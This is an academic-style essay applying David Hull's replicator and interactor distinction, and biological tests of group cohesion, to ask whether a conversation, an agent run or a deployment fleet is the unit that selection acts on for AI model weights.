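# Whether a conversation, an agent run or a deployment fleet is the interactor in selection on AI models

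## Replicators, interactors and served AI models

In the philosophy of biology, an interactor is the entity in a selection process whose interactions with its environment cause some things to be copied more than others. The philosopher David Hull introduced the term in 1980, during a long dispute over whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms, groups or whole species. AI models raise the same question. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. Computers can copy these weights exactly, and some models' weights end up with many more copies than others. People hold conversations with a model or set it to work on long tasks, while the company that runs it monitors the totals across millions of conversations and tasks. The interactor might be the single conversation, the long task, or everything that the model's running copies do between them.

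The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) introduces the biological problem with a herd of deer. Faster deer escape wolves more often, so on average they leave more offspring. These offspring tend to be fast too, and over many generations the typical deer gets faster. Cells copy genes and parents pass the copies on to their fawns, but the whole deer has to escape the wolves. Speed is a property of the animal, not of its cells or the herd, and whether the animal escapes affects which genes are common later. The deer eventually dies, and because deer reproduce sexually, its particular combination of genes breaks up even if it leaves a dozen fawns.

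### From vehicles to interactors

The zoologist Richard Dawkins named these two roles in the 1970s. He called the copied thing a replicator, which he later defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). In his account, replicators last (longevity), multiply (fecundity) and are copied accurately (copy-fidelity). It is the type that lasts, since no physical stretch of DNA survives for long. Dawkins called the deer a vehicle, a fairly discrete object that houses replicators and can be thought of as a machine for preserving and spreading them. He came to think vehicles mattered much less than replicators, and eventually wrote that he had coined the word "not to praise it but to bury it".

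Hull objected that Dawkins gave replicators two roles, copying themselves and affecting the world in ways that influenced their own survival. He kept "replicator" for the first role and replaced "vehicle" with "interactor" for the second, because a vehicle contains its replicators and many things that affect copying don't. DNA, for instance, is itself the replicator, but it also interacts with the rest of the cell when it unwinds to replicate.

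*A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (Hull, 1988) gives the definitions most people now quote. A replicator is "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An interactor is something that "interacts as a cohesive whole with its environment", and its interactions must cause differential replication. Replication is differential when some replicators leave more copies, or last longer, than their rivals. Selection is the process in which interactors die out or multiply at different rates, causing the replicators that produced them to persist at different rates.

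Hull's 1980 definitions were slightly different. Godfrey-Smith (2000) points out in *The Replicator in Retrospect* that in the earlier definitions a replicator passed on its structure "directly" and an interactor dealt with its environment "directly". The 1980 interactor also acted in such a way that replication "is differential", whereas the 1988 interactor has to cause the difference. With AI models, many steps can separate a satisfied user from an extra copy of the weights, including subscriptions, usage reports and a manager's decision to pay for more chips. Both definitions allow for these steps, because even in 1980 "directly" described how the interactor meets its environment, not how soon the copies follow. The 1988 definition is better here because it makes clear that the connection has to be causal.

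Hull's definition of an interactor has two requirements, and a candidate can meet one without the other. The first is cohesion, which means that the candidate interacts with its environment as a whole rather than as separate parts. Philosophers have proposed formal tests for this. The second is causation, which means that the interaction affects which replicators gain copies. Hull remarks that nature contains many cohesive wholes but that very few of them are interactors. A boulder is cohesive, for example, but no replicator does better or worse because of how it rolls. Replicator frequencies can also change by chance, without an interactor, which biologists call drift. If a landslide happens to kill more fast deer than slow ones, the herd's genes change, but no interactor is responsible. Similarly, an old set of weights could outlast its rivals because nobody remembered to clear out a storage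 folder, rather than because of anything it did for a user.

Hull also holds that an entity counts as an interactor only while it is functioning as one in the process in question. He gives the example of a colonial wasp whose hive starts with several queens. Over time all but one die, and the focus of selection widens from the individual wasp to the hive. There can also be more than one interactor. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, hold that interactors exist at several levels of organisation, including genes and organisms. So even if single conversations are interactors, the whole body of running copies could also be one.

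According to Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson complained that Hull never defined the interactor precisely enough to decide cases with rival candidates. Godfrey-Smith agrees that the definition is hard to apply to such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on units of selection rejects the charge of vagueness because biologists have statistical methods for identifying interactors. Those methods need measurements of traits and reproductive success at more than one level. An AI model in service is the sort of case Sober and Wilson had in mind, with the conversation, the agent run and the deployment fleet as candidates, so Hull's definition alone is unlikely to settle which is the interactor.

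### Three questions to keep apart from this one

Hull's distinction did a lot to calm the original dispute. In *Groups on Groups*, the philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd (2000) recalls that both camps accepted his paper, and that one apparent disagreement, over whether selection acts on genes or organisms, disappeared once people saw that they were talking about different roles. Lloyd then found two more questions mixed together in the same debates, making four in all: what interacts with the environment, what gets copied (the replicator), what has the adaptations, and what benefits in the long run.

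Finding an interactor at some level does not mean that anything at that level has adaptations, and this distinction is the easiest one to miss. When soot darkened the English countryside, dark peppered moths became more common because they suited the new surroundings better. The moths were interactors, but selection built no new mechanism. It only changed the proportions of dark and light moths, and dark moths had existed all along. In *Units of Selection*, Suárez and Lloyd use the honeybee's barbed sting as an example of an adaptation. A bee that stings dies, but the colony is safer for it, so they treat the colony as the thing that shows the adaptation.

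On the question of who benefits, Dawkins wrote in *Replicators and Vehicles* that "all adaptations are for the preservation of DNA". Godfrey-Smith doubts that this is a real scientific question. He argues that there are facts about which entities survived and multiplied, but no further fact about an ultimate beneficiary. Suárez and Lloyd now use a shorter list of three roles, which omits the beneficiary.

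Some philosophers reject separating questions about the unit of selection. Suárez and Lloyd quote Godfrey-Smith, writing in 2009, as saying that these questions are not ambiguous and that the units are simply the members of the evolving population. For AI models the separation is still useful, because it is easy to answer one of the other questions by mistake. A company may profit from a popular chatbot, and training may have given the chatbot a manner that people like, but neither fact settles whether the interactor is a conversation or something larger.

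### How a provider serves a model

Training a language model produces a file of numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, and the file can take up hundreds of gigabytes. To run the model, a provider loads the weights into the memory of a group of specialised chips. Each loaded set is a served copy. A popular model needs many served copies, often spread over several data centres, all with the same weights. Routing software sends each incoming request to a copy that has room for it.

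Each served copy handles many users at once. A language model writes its reply one token, or small piece of text, at a time, and a single pass through the weights can produce the next token for a whole batch of unrelated requests. The software keeps a separate working record for each request, and in ordinary service no request alters the weights. When a chatbot appears to remember what someone told it ten minutes ago, this is usually because the earlier messages are in its context, the text the model works from when it writes the next reply. The context does not have to stay on one machine, so successive turns of a chat can run on different served copies, in different buildings, without the user noticing.

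The candidates for the interactor do not correspond to particular pieces of hardware the way a deer corresponds to a particular body.

The first candidate, a conversation, is a single context that grows turn by turn and then ends. For example, a student asks a chatbot why her titration result is off, pastes in her figures, argues with the first answer, gets a better one on the fourth turn and closes the window.

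An agent run lasts longer than a conversation and acts on more than the user. Suppose an engineer tells a model to move a company's billing program from one database to another. The model uses software tools to read files, edit code and run tests, and it saves notes on its progress because the full history will not fit in its context. The run ends nine hours later, when the program works or the engineer gives up on it. It may have involved thousands of separate requests to the provider's machines.

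The deployment fleet is all the served copies of one set of weights and everything they carry. On a given day it includes the student's chat, the billing job and perhaps several million other exchanges. No user interacts with the whole fleet, but the provider does in a sense, since its reports for that day cover all of these exchanges.

A single served copy of a model, a possible fourth candidate, makes a poor interactor because every copy has the same weights and which one answers the student is largely an accident of routing. It would be the obvious choice for anyone who kept Dawkins's term, "vehicle", because it houses the weights. A conversation houses no weights, so it would not qualify as a vehicle, but Hull's definition of an interactor has no such requirement.

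### What counts as replication of the weights

Asking which unit is the interactor presupposes a replicator, assumed here to be the weights. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection does not strictly need replicators, only offspring that resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. But weights fit the narrower notion of a replicator well, because computers copy them without error. It does not matter that the weights do none of the copying themselves. Godfrey-Smith compares a replicator to a page on a photocopier. The machine does the copying, but the page is responsible for what the copy looks like, which he considers enough to make it a replicator.

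Under a condition in Hull's paper, a gene is not a replicator if it only serves as a template for copies that never produce copies of their own. Served copies of a model are often like those copies. The provider loads them from a stored file and wipes them when demand falls, and nobody copies anything from them. Dawkins distinguished germ-line replicators from dead-end replicators, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* gives the DNA in a chicken's egg as an example of the first and the DNA in its wing as an example of the second. On this comparison, the stored file is like the DNA in the egg and the served copies are like the DNA in the wing. Counting served copies is then a little like counting a chicken's cells, which gives some indication of how well the chicken is doing but not of how many descendants it has.

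The number of copies is one reasonable measure of how a set of weights fares against its rivals, but there are at least three others. One is how long the model is retained, since a provider may keep one model available for years and withdraw another after a few months. Longer retention need not create any new copies, but it is longevity in Dawkins's sense, and Hull's definition of selection refers to perpetuation, which covers lasting as well as multiplying.

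When developers publish a model's weights, downloads are another measure. Each download is an exact copy that its holder can copy again, so downloads meet Hull's condition about chains of copies better than served copies do.

A developer can also train a successor from existing weights. The training changes those weights, so whether their structure passes on "largely intact" becomes a matter of degree. Under Godfrey-Smith's test, one thing is a replicate of another if the two are similar in the relevant respects and the earlier one is responsible for the similarity. A lightly retrained model should pass this test, but a model trained from scratch does not, even if it is sold under the old name with a higher version number.

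These measures can rank the same models differently. A model available only through its maker's own service might run as thousands of served copies but have no downloads, and it would leave no descendants if the maker trained its next model from scratch. A small model with published weights could have few served copies but hundreds of retrained descendants. On any of these measures, a model's weights have to be compared with rival weights, because replication isn't differential if every model's copies double in a year.

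The interactor may also depend on which copies are counted. A provider that adds served copies because traffic has risen is responding to total traffic across millions of conversations. A development team choosing which of two sets of weights to train further might look at a few hundred long test runs. Hull counts something as an interactor only in the process where it plays that part, so an agent run could be an interactor when the copies counted are successors but not when they are extra served copies.

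## What it takes to interact as a cohesive whole

In 1966 the biologist George Williams contrasted a herd of fleet, or fast, deer with a fleet herd of deer. In a herd of fleet deer, each animal runs from the wolves on its own, and the herd loses few members because they are fast. A fleet herd would have a speed of its own that protected the deer in a way their individual speeds did not. Someone who looked only at herds could easily confuse the two, because herds of fast deer grow and herds of slow deer shrink. This looks like selection acting on herds even if the wolves only ever chase single deer.

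The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this a cross-level by-product, an apparent selection effect at one level that is only the sum of effects at a lower level. Musk oxen, by contrast, stand in a ring with their horns facing outwards when wolves approach. A lone ox can't form a ring, and the wolves have to deal with the ring as a whole. Hull's requirement that an interactor act as a cohesive whole should exclude the herd of deer and include the ring of oxen, but a biologist can't tell from the word "cohesive" how to check. Since the 1980s, philosophers and biologists have proposed several tests.

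### Separating an individual's trait from its group's

In 1984, Sober described a case in which tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and everyone lives in groups, but the groups don't affect how many offspring anyone leaves. Suppose one group of four has three tall members and another group of four has one, and each tall individual leaves three offspring while each short one leaves one. Tall individuals make up half the parents but 12 of the 16 offspring. The taller group also leaves more offspring, ten compared with six.

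A formula that George Price published in the early 1970s shows how misleading this can be. Let w be an individual's fitness, here its number of offspring, and let z be its height, with 1 for tall and 0 for short. If offspring have exactly their parents' height, then

mean w × change in mean z = Cov(w, z)

where the covariance on the right measures how far height and fitness go together. Here both sides equal 0.5. Price also split the covariance into a part between groups and an average part within them. The part between groups comes to 0.125, so a quarter of the change looks like group selection, although by assumption there is none. Moving the same eight individuals around alters that share. It falls to zero if each group has two tall members, and it rises to the whole change if all the tall ones live together.

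Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth introduced a better method, contextual analysis, to biologists in 1987. It is a regression of individual fitness on two things at once, the individual's own trait z and the mean trait of its group, Z:

w = c + b·z + a·Z + error

The number b is the effect of being taller when the group's mean height stays the same. The number a is the effect of living in a taller group when the individual's own height stays the same, and c is a constant. Putting this equation into Price's formula gives b·Var(z) + a·Cov(Z, z) on the right. Because Z is just the average of z within each group, Cov(Z, z) equals Var(Z), so

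mean w × change in mean z = b·Var(z) + a·Var(Z)

Lloyd's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on units of selection gives the result in this form. In Sober's case, b is 2 and a is 0, because a tall individual leaves two more offspring than a short one whichever group it lives in. The variance of z is 0.25, so the individual term accounts for the whole 0.5 and the group term is zero.

Now suppose that tall members also spot wolves early and warn their whole group, so that on average w = 1 + z + 2Z. A short individual then leaves 2.5 offspring in the taller group and only 1.5 in the other. The individual term is 0.25 and the group term is 2 × 0.0625, or 0.125, so a third of the change now comes from the groups.

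Contextual analysis is now the usual method in experiments and field studies of selection at several levels. But Heisler and Damuth warned that it can't establish causes by itself, according to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If tall groups happen to live in the best valley, *a* will be positive even though their height doesn't help them. A biologist still has to find out how the group's trait produces the extra offspring.

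The method also needs the right data, as a long debate about a rabbit virus showed. The Australian authorities released the myxoma virus to kill rabbits, and after some years the surviving rabbits had become resistant and the virus less deadly. Some biologists attributed the milder virus to selection among individual viruses, others to selection among the groups of viruses living in different rabbits. Models of both kinds predicted the same decline. Lloyd pointed out in the 1980s that nobody could do the analysis, because nobody knew whether each rabbit had received one strain of virus or a mixture. If every rabbit carries a single strain, each virus is exactly as deadly as its group's average, so z and Z are equal and no regression can separate their effects. The same difficulty arises for served copies of a model, which all have identical weights.

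### Whether the whole is more than a sum

Another test, which the philosopher William Wimsatt proposed and Lloyd developed in the 1980s, looks at how the fitness of a whole depends on the fitness of its parts. If a group is a mere by-product, its fitness is just a sum:

Ω = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here Ω is the group's fitness and each w is the fitness of one member. The taller group in Sober's case has a fitness of 3 + 3 + 3 + 1, which is the sum of its members' fitnesses with no additional group effect.

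Under the Wimsatt-Lloyd additivity criterion, a whole is a unit of selection if it meets two conditions. First, some of the variance in fitness among wholes must be additive, meaning roughly that fitness rises or falls steadily with the whole's trait. Selection needs this kind of variance to work. Second, this additive variance must not come entirely from adding up the fitnesses of the parts. Sober's groups meet the first condition but not the second.

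The sickle-cell gene is an example of parts whose effects aren't additive. One copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Suppose in a malarial region 85 per cent of children with no copies survive, 95 per cent of those with one and 20 per cent of those with two. The first copy raises survival by 10 percentage points and the second lowers it by 75. Because a copy makes no fixed contribution, the differences in survival belong to whole children rather than to single copies of the gene.

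Sober and Wilson objected in 1994 that additivity has nothing to do with units of selection. Suppose packs of four, five and six wolves kill four, five and six moose a month, while a lone wolf kills none. Across these packs, each extra wolf adds one moose to the monthly kill, so the effect of pack size is additive, even though hunting moose is clearly something the pack does as a whole.

The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat resolves this by distinguishing two meanings of "additive". In the first, each part makes a steady contribution when biologists compare wholes only with other wholes, as with the packs. In the second, the whole's trait equals the sum of what its parts do when biologists measure them alone. The wolves' separate totals add up to zero moose, so the pack is far from additive in the second sense. Bourrat accepts Sober and Wilson's objection to the Wimsatt-Lloyd criterion, which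 uses the first meaning, but thinks additivity in the second sense is what matters. Geneticists make a similar distinction, because genes can interact heavily inside each organism even when geneticists find almost no statistical interaction across the population.

### Screening off

Robert Brandon, another philosopher of biology, took a different approach in 1982. He borrowed an idea about causes from Hans Reichenbach. Suppose that a deer's genes affect its speed, and its speed affects whether it escapes. Once a biologist knows how fast the deer runs, learning about its genes doesn't improve the prediction. Knowing only the genes gives a worse prediction, because food and injuries affect speed too. Speed then "screens off" the genes from the escape, and in symbols

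P(escape | genes, speed) = P(escape | speed) ≠ P(escape | genes)

For Brandon this explained why selection acts on the deer's speed directly and on its genes only indirectly. Extending the idea from a deer to a group means asking whether the group's trait Z screens off the properties of its members, p₁ to pₙ. With E standing for expected value, the group is a unit of selection if

E(Ω | p₁, …, pₙ, Z) = E(Ω | Z) ≠ E(Ω | p₁, …, pₙ)

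Sober's groups fail this test, as they should. The mean height can be calculated from a list of everyone's height, so it adds no predictive information to the list.

Sober and Wilson argued that every other group fails Brandon's condition as well. A complete list of the members' properties includes where each one stands and what it is doing. For the musk oxen, such a list already describes the ring. Adding Z therefore makes no difference, so E(Ω | p₁, …, pₙ, Z) must equal E(Ω | p₁, …, pₙ). But the first half of the condition requires E(Ω | p₁, …, pₙ, Z) to equal E(Ω | Z). E(Ω | Z) would then equal E(Ω | p₁, …, pₙ), which the second half rules out. No whole can screen off all the properties of its parts, since those properties together fix what the whole is like.

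Bourrat suggests fixing this by listing only the parts' intrinsic properties, those that don't depend on their surroundings. An ox's weight, age and strength might count, but not its place in the ring. Ten strong oxen may or may not form a ring, so the list no longer determines how they will fare against wolves, and the ring can pass the test.

This revised test also has an advantage over contextual analysis and the additivity criterion, which both depend on variance in fitness. If a disease killed every slow deer and left a herd of equally fast ones, fitness would no longer vary with speed. Neither method could identify the deer as a unit of selection, although the deer would be the same kind of animal as before. Bourrat would say the deer has stopped being an actual unit of selection but is still a potential one, because selection could act on it again if slower deer appeared. He thinks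 "unit of selection" should mean a potential unit.

Hull, by contrast, counted only actual interactors. Damuth and Heisler likewise thought that only empirical work could show whether a possible unit was acting as one at a given moment. The two views are compatible if biologists use a test for potential units to identify cohesive wholes, and investigate separately whether those wholes affect what gets copied.

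### The arbitrary unit problem

Contextual analysis, additivity and screening off share a weakness, which is that someone has to decide what the groups are before applying them. This causes little trouble with rabbits or packs of wolves, but it is a problem with a long row of plants on a riverbank, each shading its neighbours. A botanist could divide the row into groups of ten and find that a plant's group affects its growth, because its neighbours do. Starting the divisions three plants further along would produce different groups that are equally justified.

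Godfrey-Smith has explained that the relation between individuals in such cases isn't transitive, as membership of the same group is. If one wolf is in the same pack as a second, and the second is in the same pack as a third, then the first and third are in the same pack. But the first plant in the row is next to the second, and the second is next to the third, without the first being next to the third. The plants influence each other without forming groups.

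Bourrat calls this the arbitrary unit problem. If the amount of group selection depends on where an observer happens to draw the boundaries between groups, it is hard to see how group selection could explain anything. The philosopher Glymour had reached a similar diagnosis in 2017 and suggested that the problem had no solution.

In 2022 Bourrat proposed two preliminary conditions for a potential unit of selection. The first, functional nonadditivity, means that the whole's trait differs from the sum of what its parts would contribute when measured separately. The wolf pack meets this condition, but Sober's tall groups don't. The second, compositional stability, means that wholes made of the same parts reliably have the same traits.

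He illustrates them with an imaginary population of black and white particles that live in groups of four. A group with two black and two white particles is spiky, and every other group is smooth. Black particles score 0 and white ones 1, while smooth groups score 0 and spiky ones 1. If each white particle added the same amount to its group's score, a group with one would score 0.25 and a group with two would score 0.5. Instead, a group with one scores 0, a group with two scores 1, and a group with three scores 0 again, so the groups are functionally nonadditive.

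Suppose an observer doesn't know where the groups are and tries different grids. One grid fits the real groups. Another has boxes of the right size but sits one particle too far to the left, so each box contains part of one group and part of its neighbour. Bourrat describes this as the right scale but the wrong phase. A third grid has the wrong scale, with boxes that hold only two particles. All three grids meet functional nonadditivity, so it can't distinguish between them, but compositional stability can.

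| Grid | Contents of the boxes compared | Scores found | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four particles, on the real groups | Two black, two white | 1 | Yes |
| Four particles, shifted by one | Two black, two white | 0, 0.5 or 1 | No |
| Two particles | One black, one white | 0, 0.25 or 0.5 | No |

Boxes with the same contents always get the same score on the right grid, but they get different scores on the wrong grids because the real boundaries cut through them in different places. If no grid of any size or position passes, as one would expect with the riverbank plants, that is evidence that there are no groups.

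Compositional stability is a less reliable test than it appears in this example. Arbitrary groups could pass by chance on a single trait, so Bourrat recommends checking several traits under different conditions. Real wholes also never match exactly, so the observer has to decide how similar they must be.

Compositional stability, taken literally, also ignores how the parts of a whole are arranged. Ethanol and dimethyl ether molecules contain the same atoms, joined differently, but at room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. The condition would therefore count against both molecules, although both are clear examples of cohesive wholes. The obvious remedy is to include the order and arrangement of the parts in the description of the whole. But the condition becomes useless if the description is so detailed that no two wholes share it, because there is then nothing to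 compare.

Lloyd doesn't accept that the older tests needed fixing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she replies that scientists must choose real biological groups themselves and shouldn't expect a statistical tool to do it for them. That reply is fair when scientists already know what the groups are, as a zoologist does after watching a wolf pack eat, sleep and travel together. It helps less in an unfamiliar case where people disagree about the groups, as they may over whether an AI model's interactor is a conversation or a fleet.

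### The dispute over the word "cohesive"

A simpler disagreement, about what Hull's word "cohesive" means, underlies these technical ones. Okasha, Bourrat and Austin Booth have questioned whether some supposed interactors are cohesive enough for the role. One disputed case is an animal together with the microbes living in it. The microbes may have come from many places and may reproduce separately from their host.

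Lloyd answers that the critics have the wrong kind of cohesion in mind. In her account, an interactor has to be cohesive in how it interacts with its environment, but its parts don't have to be physically joined and it doesn't need a body. The evidence for this cohesion is an effect on fitness that comes from a trait of the whole and doesn't reduce to effects at a lower level. Contextual analysis is meant to detect such effects. She thinks the critics usually go wrong by also expecting an interactor to have adaptations of its own, such as parts that evolved to work together for the good of the whole.

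Breeding experiments give Lloyd some support. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed studies of cannibalism in flour beetles and egg laying in hens, among others, and concluded that artificial selection on groups can hold back traits that are good for an individual but bad for its group. Selecting whole flocks changes what hens are like, even though a flock is nothing like an organism. Even Williams, whose example of the fleet deer had done much to make biologists suspicious of group selection, wrote in a 1990 review of Lloyd's book that her treatment of the subject made more sense than any other he had seen.

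Hull's view of individuality is closer to the critics' position than Lloyd's reading suggests. Prieto's *Individuality and Selection Redux* quotes him as saying that individuality is "inherent in selection processes, not incidental to them". For Hull, an individual is cohesive and continuous, with a definite place in space and fairly sharp beginnings and endings in time. But his definition of an interactor says only that the entity interacts as a cohesive whole. That describes how it acts on a particular occasion, so an ox ring that forms for ten minutes and then breaks up could satisfy the definition.

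Prieto thinks Hull was wrong to tie selection so closely to individuality. He divides individuality into three properties: unity, which holds the parts together and separates them from everything else; identity, which makes a thing distinct and keeps it the same thing over time; and autonomy, the ability to exist in its own right. He argues that, of these, an interactor needs only a little unity. It can be short-lived, its parts can come and go, and it can depend on them almost entirely for its existence. It doesn't need a sharp boundary, as long as its parts affect one another's fitness.

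This condition is very easy to meet. The plants on the riverbank affect one another's fitness, so any stretch of the bank would qualify, including overlapping ones. The condition also requires the parts to have some fitness of their own, which is true of wolves but not obviously of the messages in a conversation.

Some authors would weaken the cohesion requirement further. *Towards a More General Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection* (Papale and Doolittle 2024) draws on Hull's framework to extend what Darwinian explanations can cover, and Prieto describes the result as a general account of interactors without cohesion. He also cites the ecologist Sébastien Ibanez, who argues that ecosystems can evolve by natural selection even though they don't meet the usual definitions of an individual. Anyone who gives up cohesion needs another way to rule out the herd of fleet deer, which also does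 better or worse than other herds and leaves more or fewer descendants.

Lloyd's reading of Hull's definition is the better one because it separates the question of what interacts from the question of what has adaptations. It also doesn't rule out candidates just because they are brief or have no body. But it doesn't solve the arbitrary unit problem, so anyone who adopts it still needs something like Bourrat's conditions to say where a whole begins and ends.

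### Questions to put to a candidate

To find out whether the candidate's trait is more than a sum, one measures the parts separately, adds up the results and compares the total with what the whole does. Four wolves hunting alone kill no moose and a pack of four kills several, so the pack's hunting is more than a sum, unlike the average height of Sober's groups. When nobody can measure the parts alone, contextual analysis gives weaker evidence, since it only compares parts that are already in groups.

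There should be a reason, apart from an observer's convenience, for drawing a candidate interactor's boundary around these parts and no others. One way to check is to move the boundary a little, or try larger and smaller units, and see whether similar wholes still behave alike. A physical edge isn't necessary, since the members of a wolf pack can be spread across a valley and still be a pack. Nor is it enough, since a fence around thirty plants on the riverbank wouldn't turn them into a unit.

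Neither of Bourrat's conditions involves fitness, so a whole could pass both without affecting what survives. We therefore also need to ask whether the whole interacts with its environment. Suppose that a herd of deer has a strict ranking. The ranking is a property of the herd, since a lone deer can't have a rank, and there may be no doubt about which deer belong to the herd. But if wolves take whichever deer is slowest, and rank has no effect on speed, the ranking doesn't affect which deer they take. The wolves are interacting with individual deer, whereas when musk oxen form a ring, the wolves have to deal with the group as a whole.

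## Whether a single conversation is a cohesive whole

A chat is cohesive because the model computes each reply from all the context so far. By the fourth turn, the student with the titration problem can write "but I did that already" and get a sensible answer, although the sentence means very little by itself.

Attention links the turns of a conversation. As the model processes each token, every layer produces several pairs of number lists, called keys and values. A key works as an index entry for the information in its value. For each later token, the model compares a new list, the query, with all the earlier keys and mixes in the values whose keys match best. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, count the resulting connections in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers with eight sets of keys and values in each. After 100 tokens, the next prediction draws on 8 × 80 × 100, or 64,000,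 separate connections to the earlier text, each carrying 128 numbers.

A provider's software usually stores the keys and values to save time, but any served copy of the model can rebuild them from the text because it has the same weights. A chat can therefore move between machines, so there is no cohesive piece of hardware behind it. Philosophers have run into the same difficulty when asking what people are talking to when they talk to a chatbot.

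### Chalmers's thread view

The philosopher David Chalmers had received hundreds of emails from people who had come to see a chatbot as a colleague or something closer, often with its own name. His abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes what they were talking to as a virtual entity bound to a "conversation-based memory thread". He credits this entity only with "quasi-beliefs", meaning that it behaves as if it believed things, without assuming that it has a mind. Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers admits even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs.

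Chalmers arrives at the thread by ruling out other candidates for what we are talking to. Beckmann and Butlin list his five requirements for a candidate. It must process the messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires must be reasonably coherent and match those a theorist would attribute to it.

Chalmers prefers to identify what a user talks to as a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each receives the conversation's history from the one before. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. He prefers the thread to a single instance because a provider may switch models halfway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. He compares the thread to an online shopping cart, which keeps its contents even though no single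 computer stores it throughout. The abstract model, meaning the mathematical function that its design and weights define, is unsuitable because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular machine is also unsuitable, because machines and conversations don't match up one to one.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion a user seems to talk to is an illusion, because only a written record connects one step of the conversation with the next. He imagines a patient who sees a new doctor at every appointment. The doctors are still different people, even though each one reads the previous one's notes.

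Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two doctors differ in far more than their notes, whereas two served copies of a model don't. Unlike Birch, they think the character belongs to the conversation, which the user and the model build up together, so it can survive a change of machine or even of model. For example, if a user tells a chatbot off for being condescending, it may apologise profusely when it does it again ten turns later. Their title refers to the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball called Wilson. Two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and find out, whereas Chuck and a second castaway would have no way to check their theories of Wilson's personality.

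Keeling and Street conclude that such characters plausibly have minds, but they assume that having a mind is a matter of being predictable in psychological terms, which many philosophers would reject. Cohesion requires much less than a mind. What happens early in a conversation only has to affect the later replies, and the written record Birch describes is enough for that. Birch and Chalmers disagree about whether the user is talking to someone, but they agree that the earlier parts of a conversation affect the later ones.

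### Why an interlocutor may not be an interactor

Suppose a man downloads a small model to his laptop and talks to the same character every evening for a year. He tells no one about it and sends no ratings that a developer could train on. The character could meet all five of Chalmers's requirements. But if nobody copies or deletes any weights because of these conversations, nothing in them is an interactor by Hull's definition.

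A conversation and the character in it can also begin and end at different points. A user can get round a chatbot's restrictions with a cleverly worded prompt ("jailbreaking"), and the polite assistant may abruptly become something else. Keeling and Street suggest that a new character may then have replaced the old one. But the context continues, and the user's success or failure may depend on what came both before and after the change.

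Their account also puts the character in a space that the user helps create, which raises the question of where the conversation ends and its environment begins. For Hull's purposes, it makes sense to treat the user as part of the environment and her messages as something the conversation takes in, roughly as a deer takes in grass. If the user were part of the conversation, the conversation would have very little left to interact with.

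### Replies as the parts of a tutoring chat

Bourrat's two conditions, functional nonadditivity and compositional stability, apply to wholes made of parts, and the obvious parts of a conversation are its individual replies. Suppose the chemistry student gets four replies. The model asks to see her working, points out that she read the burette upside down, gives her a hint about the calculation and then sets her a new problem. The whole chat raises her score on a ten-mark test by seven marks. Suppose similar students each see only one of these replies. The request for working and the hint don't raise their scores, the remark about the burette raises them by two marks, and the new problem raises them by one. These separate gains add up to three marks, four fewer than the gain from the whole chat, so this chat is functionally nonadditive.

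Another way to measure the parts is to send the model each of the student's messages without the earlier context and see what it writes. The separate replies would probably do even worse on this measure, because a model that receives only "but I did that already" can do little except ask what she did.

In many chats, each reply is useful independently of the others. Someone may use one chat to ask for the capital of Mongolia, convert two cups of flour to grams and find another word for "grateful". The model computes the third answer with the first two in its context, but each answer would have been just as useful alone. This conversation is like the herd of fast deer, because its usefulness is just the sum of the usefulness of its answers. Replies that share a context can make each other more useful, but they don't always.

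Conversations are compositionally stable if those with the same parts turn out alike. Hardly any two chats contain the same words, so we have to describe the replies by kind, such as asking a student to show her working or giving her a hint. We also have to include their order, because a hint about the calculation doesn't help a student who hasn't yet found her mistake. We should compare conversations with students of similar ability, just as we would compare deer that face similar wolves.

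If a log of consecutive four-reply tutoring chats is divided in the wrong places, one box might contain the last two replies to the chemistry student and the first two to a boy learning French verbs. That box has a hint, a fresh problem, a request for working and a diagnosis, which are the contents of a proper lesson in a different order. But whether the hint helps the chemistry student depends on a diagnosis outside the box, and the boy's progress depends on a hint and a problem that are also outside it. Many boxes divided this way would contain the same kinds of reply in the same order, but their results would vary with what happened outside them. This division is an example of Bourrat's wrong phase. Boxes that match the real chats should give steadier results, because each contains both the diagnosis and the hint that relies on it.

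Each reply in a conversation can depend on all the earlier ones in its own context and, in ordinary service, on none in anyone else's. Conversations therefore avoid the problem with the riverbank plants, where any stretch of the bank was as good a unit as any other. But the boundaries of a context don't always match those of a cohesive whole. If someone does a tax return in March and writes a birthday poem in May in the same window, that context probably contains two separate wholes.

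### Memory carried between chats

Many chatbots save notes about a user and add them to the context of later chats. A note that the user is vegetarian only weakly connects one recipe chat to the next. The connection is much stronger when a chatbot tutor records a student's mistakes and plans the next lesson around them. Thirty such lessons might teach the student far more than thirty unconnected ones, in which case the whole course would be functionally nonadditive and each lesson would be one of its parts.

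In Chalmers's definition, each instance in a thread receives the full history of the conversation, so a few saved notes wouldn't be enough to continue the thread. This requirement has the advantage of clear boundaries, which would be lost if notes were enough. Suppose a note from the first chat affects the second, and a note from the second affects the third, but the user deletes the first note before the third begins. The first chat then has no direct influence on the third. As with the riverbank, how many chats to count as one whole becomes partly a matter of choice.

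*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that persistent memory and a longer lifetime might one day justify talk of an AI agent's selfhood. An interactor doesn't need a self, but the same changes make it more plausible that the interactor is a series of chats rather than each separate chat.

### A change of model in mid-conversation

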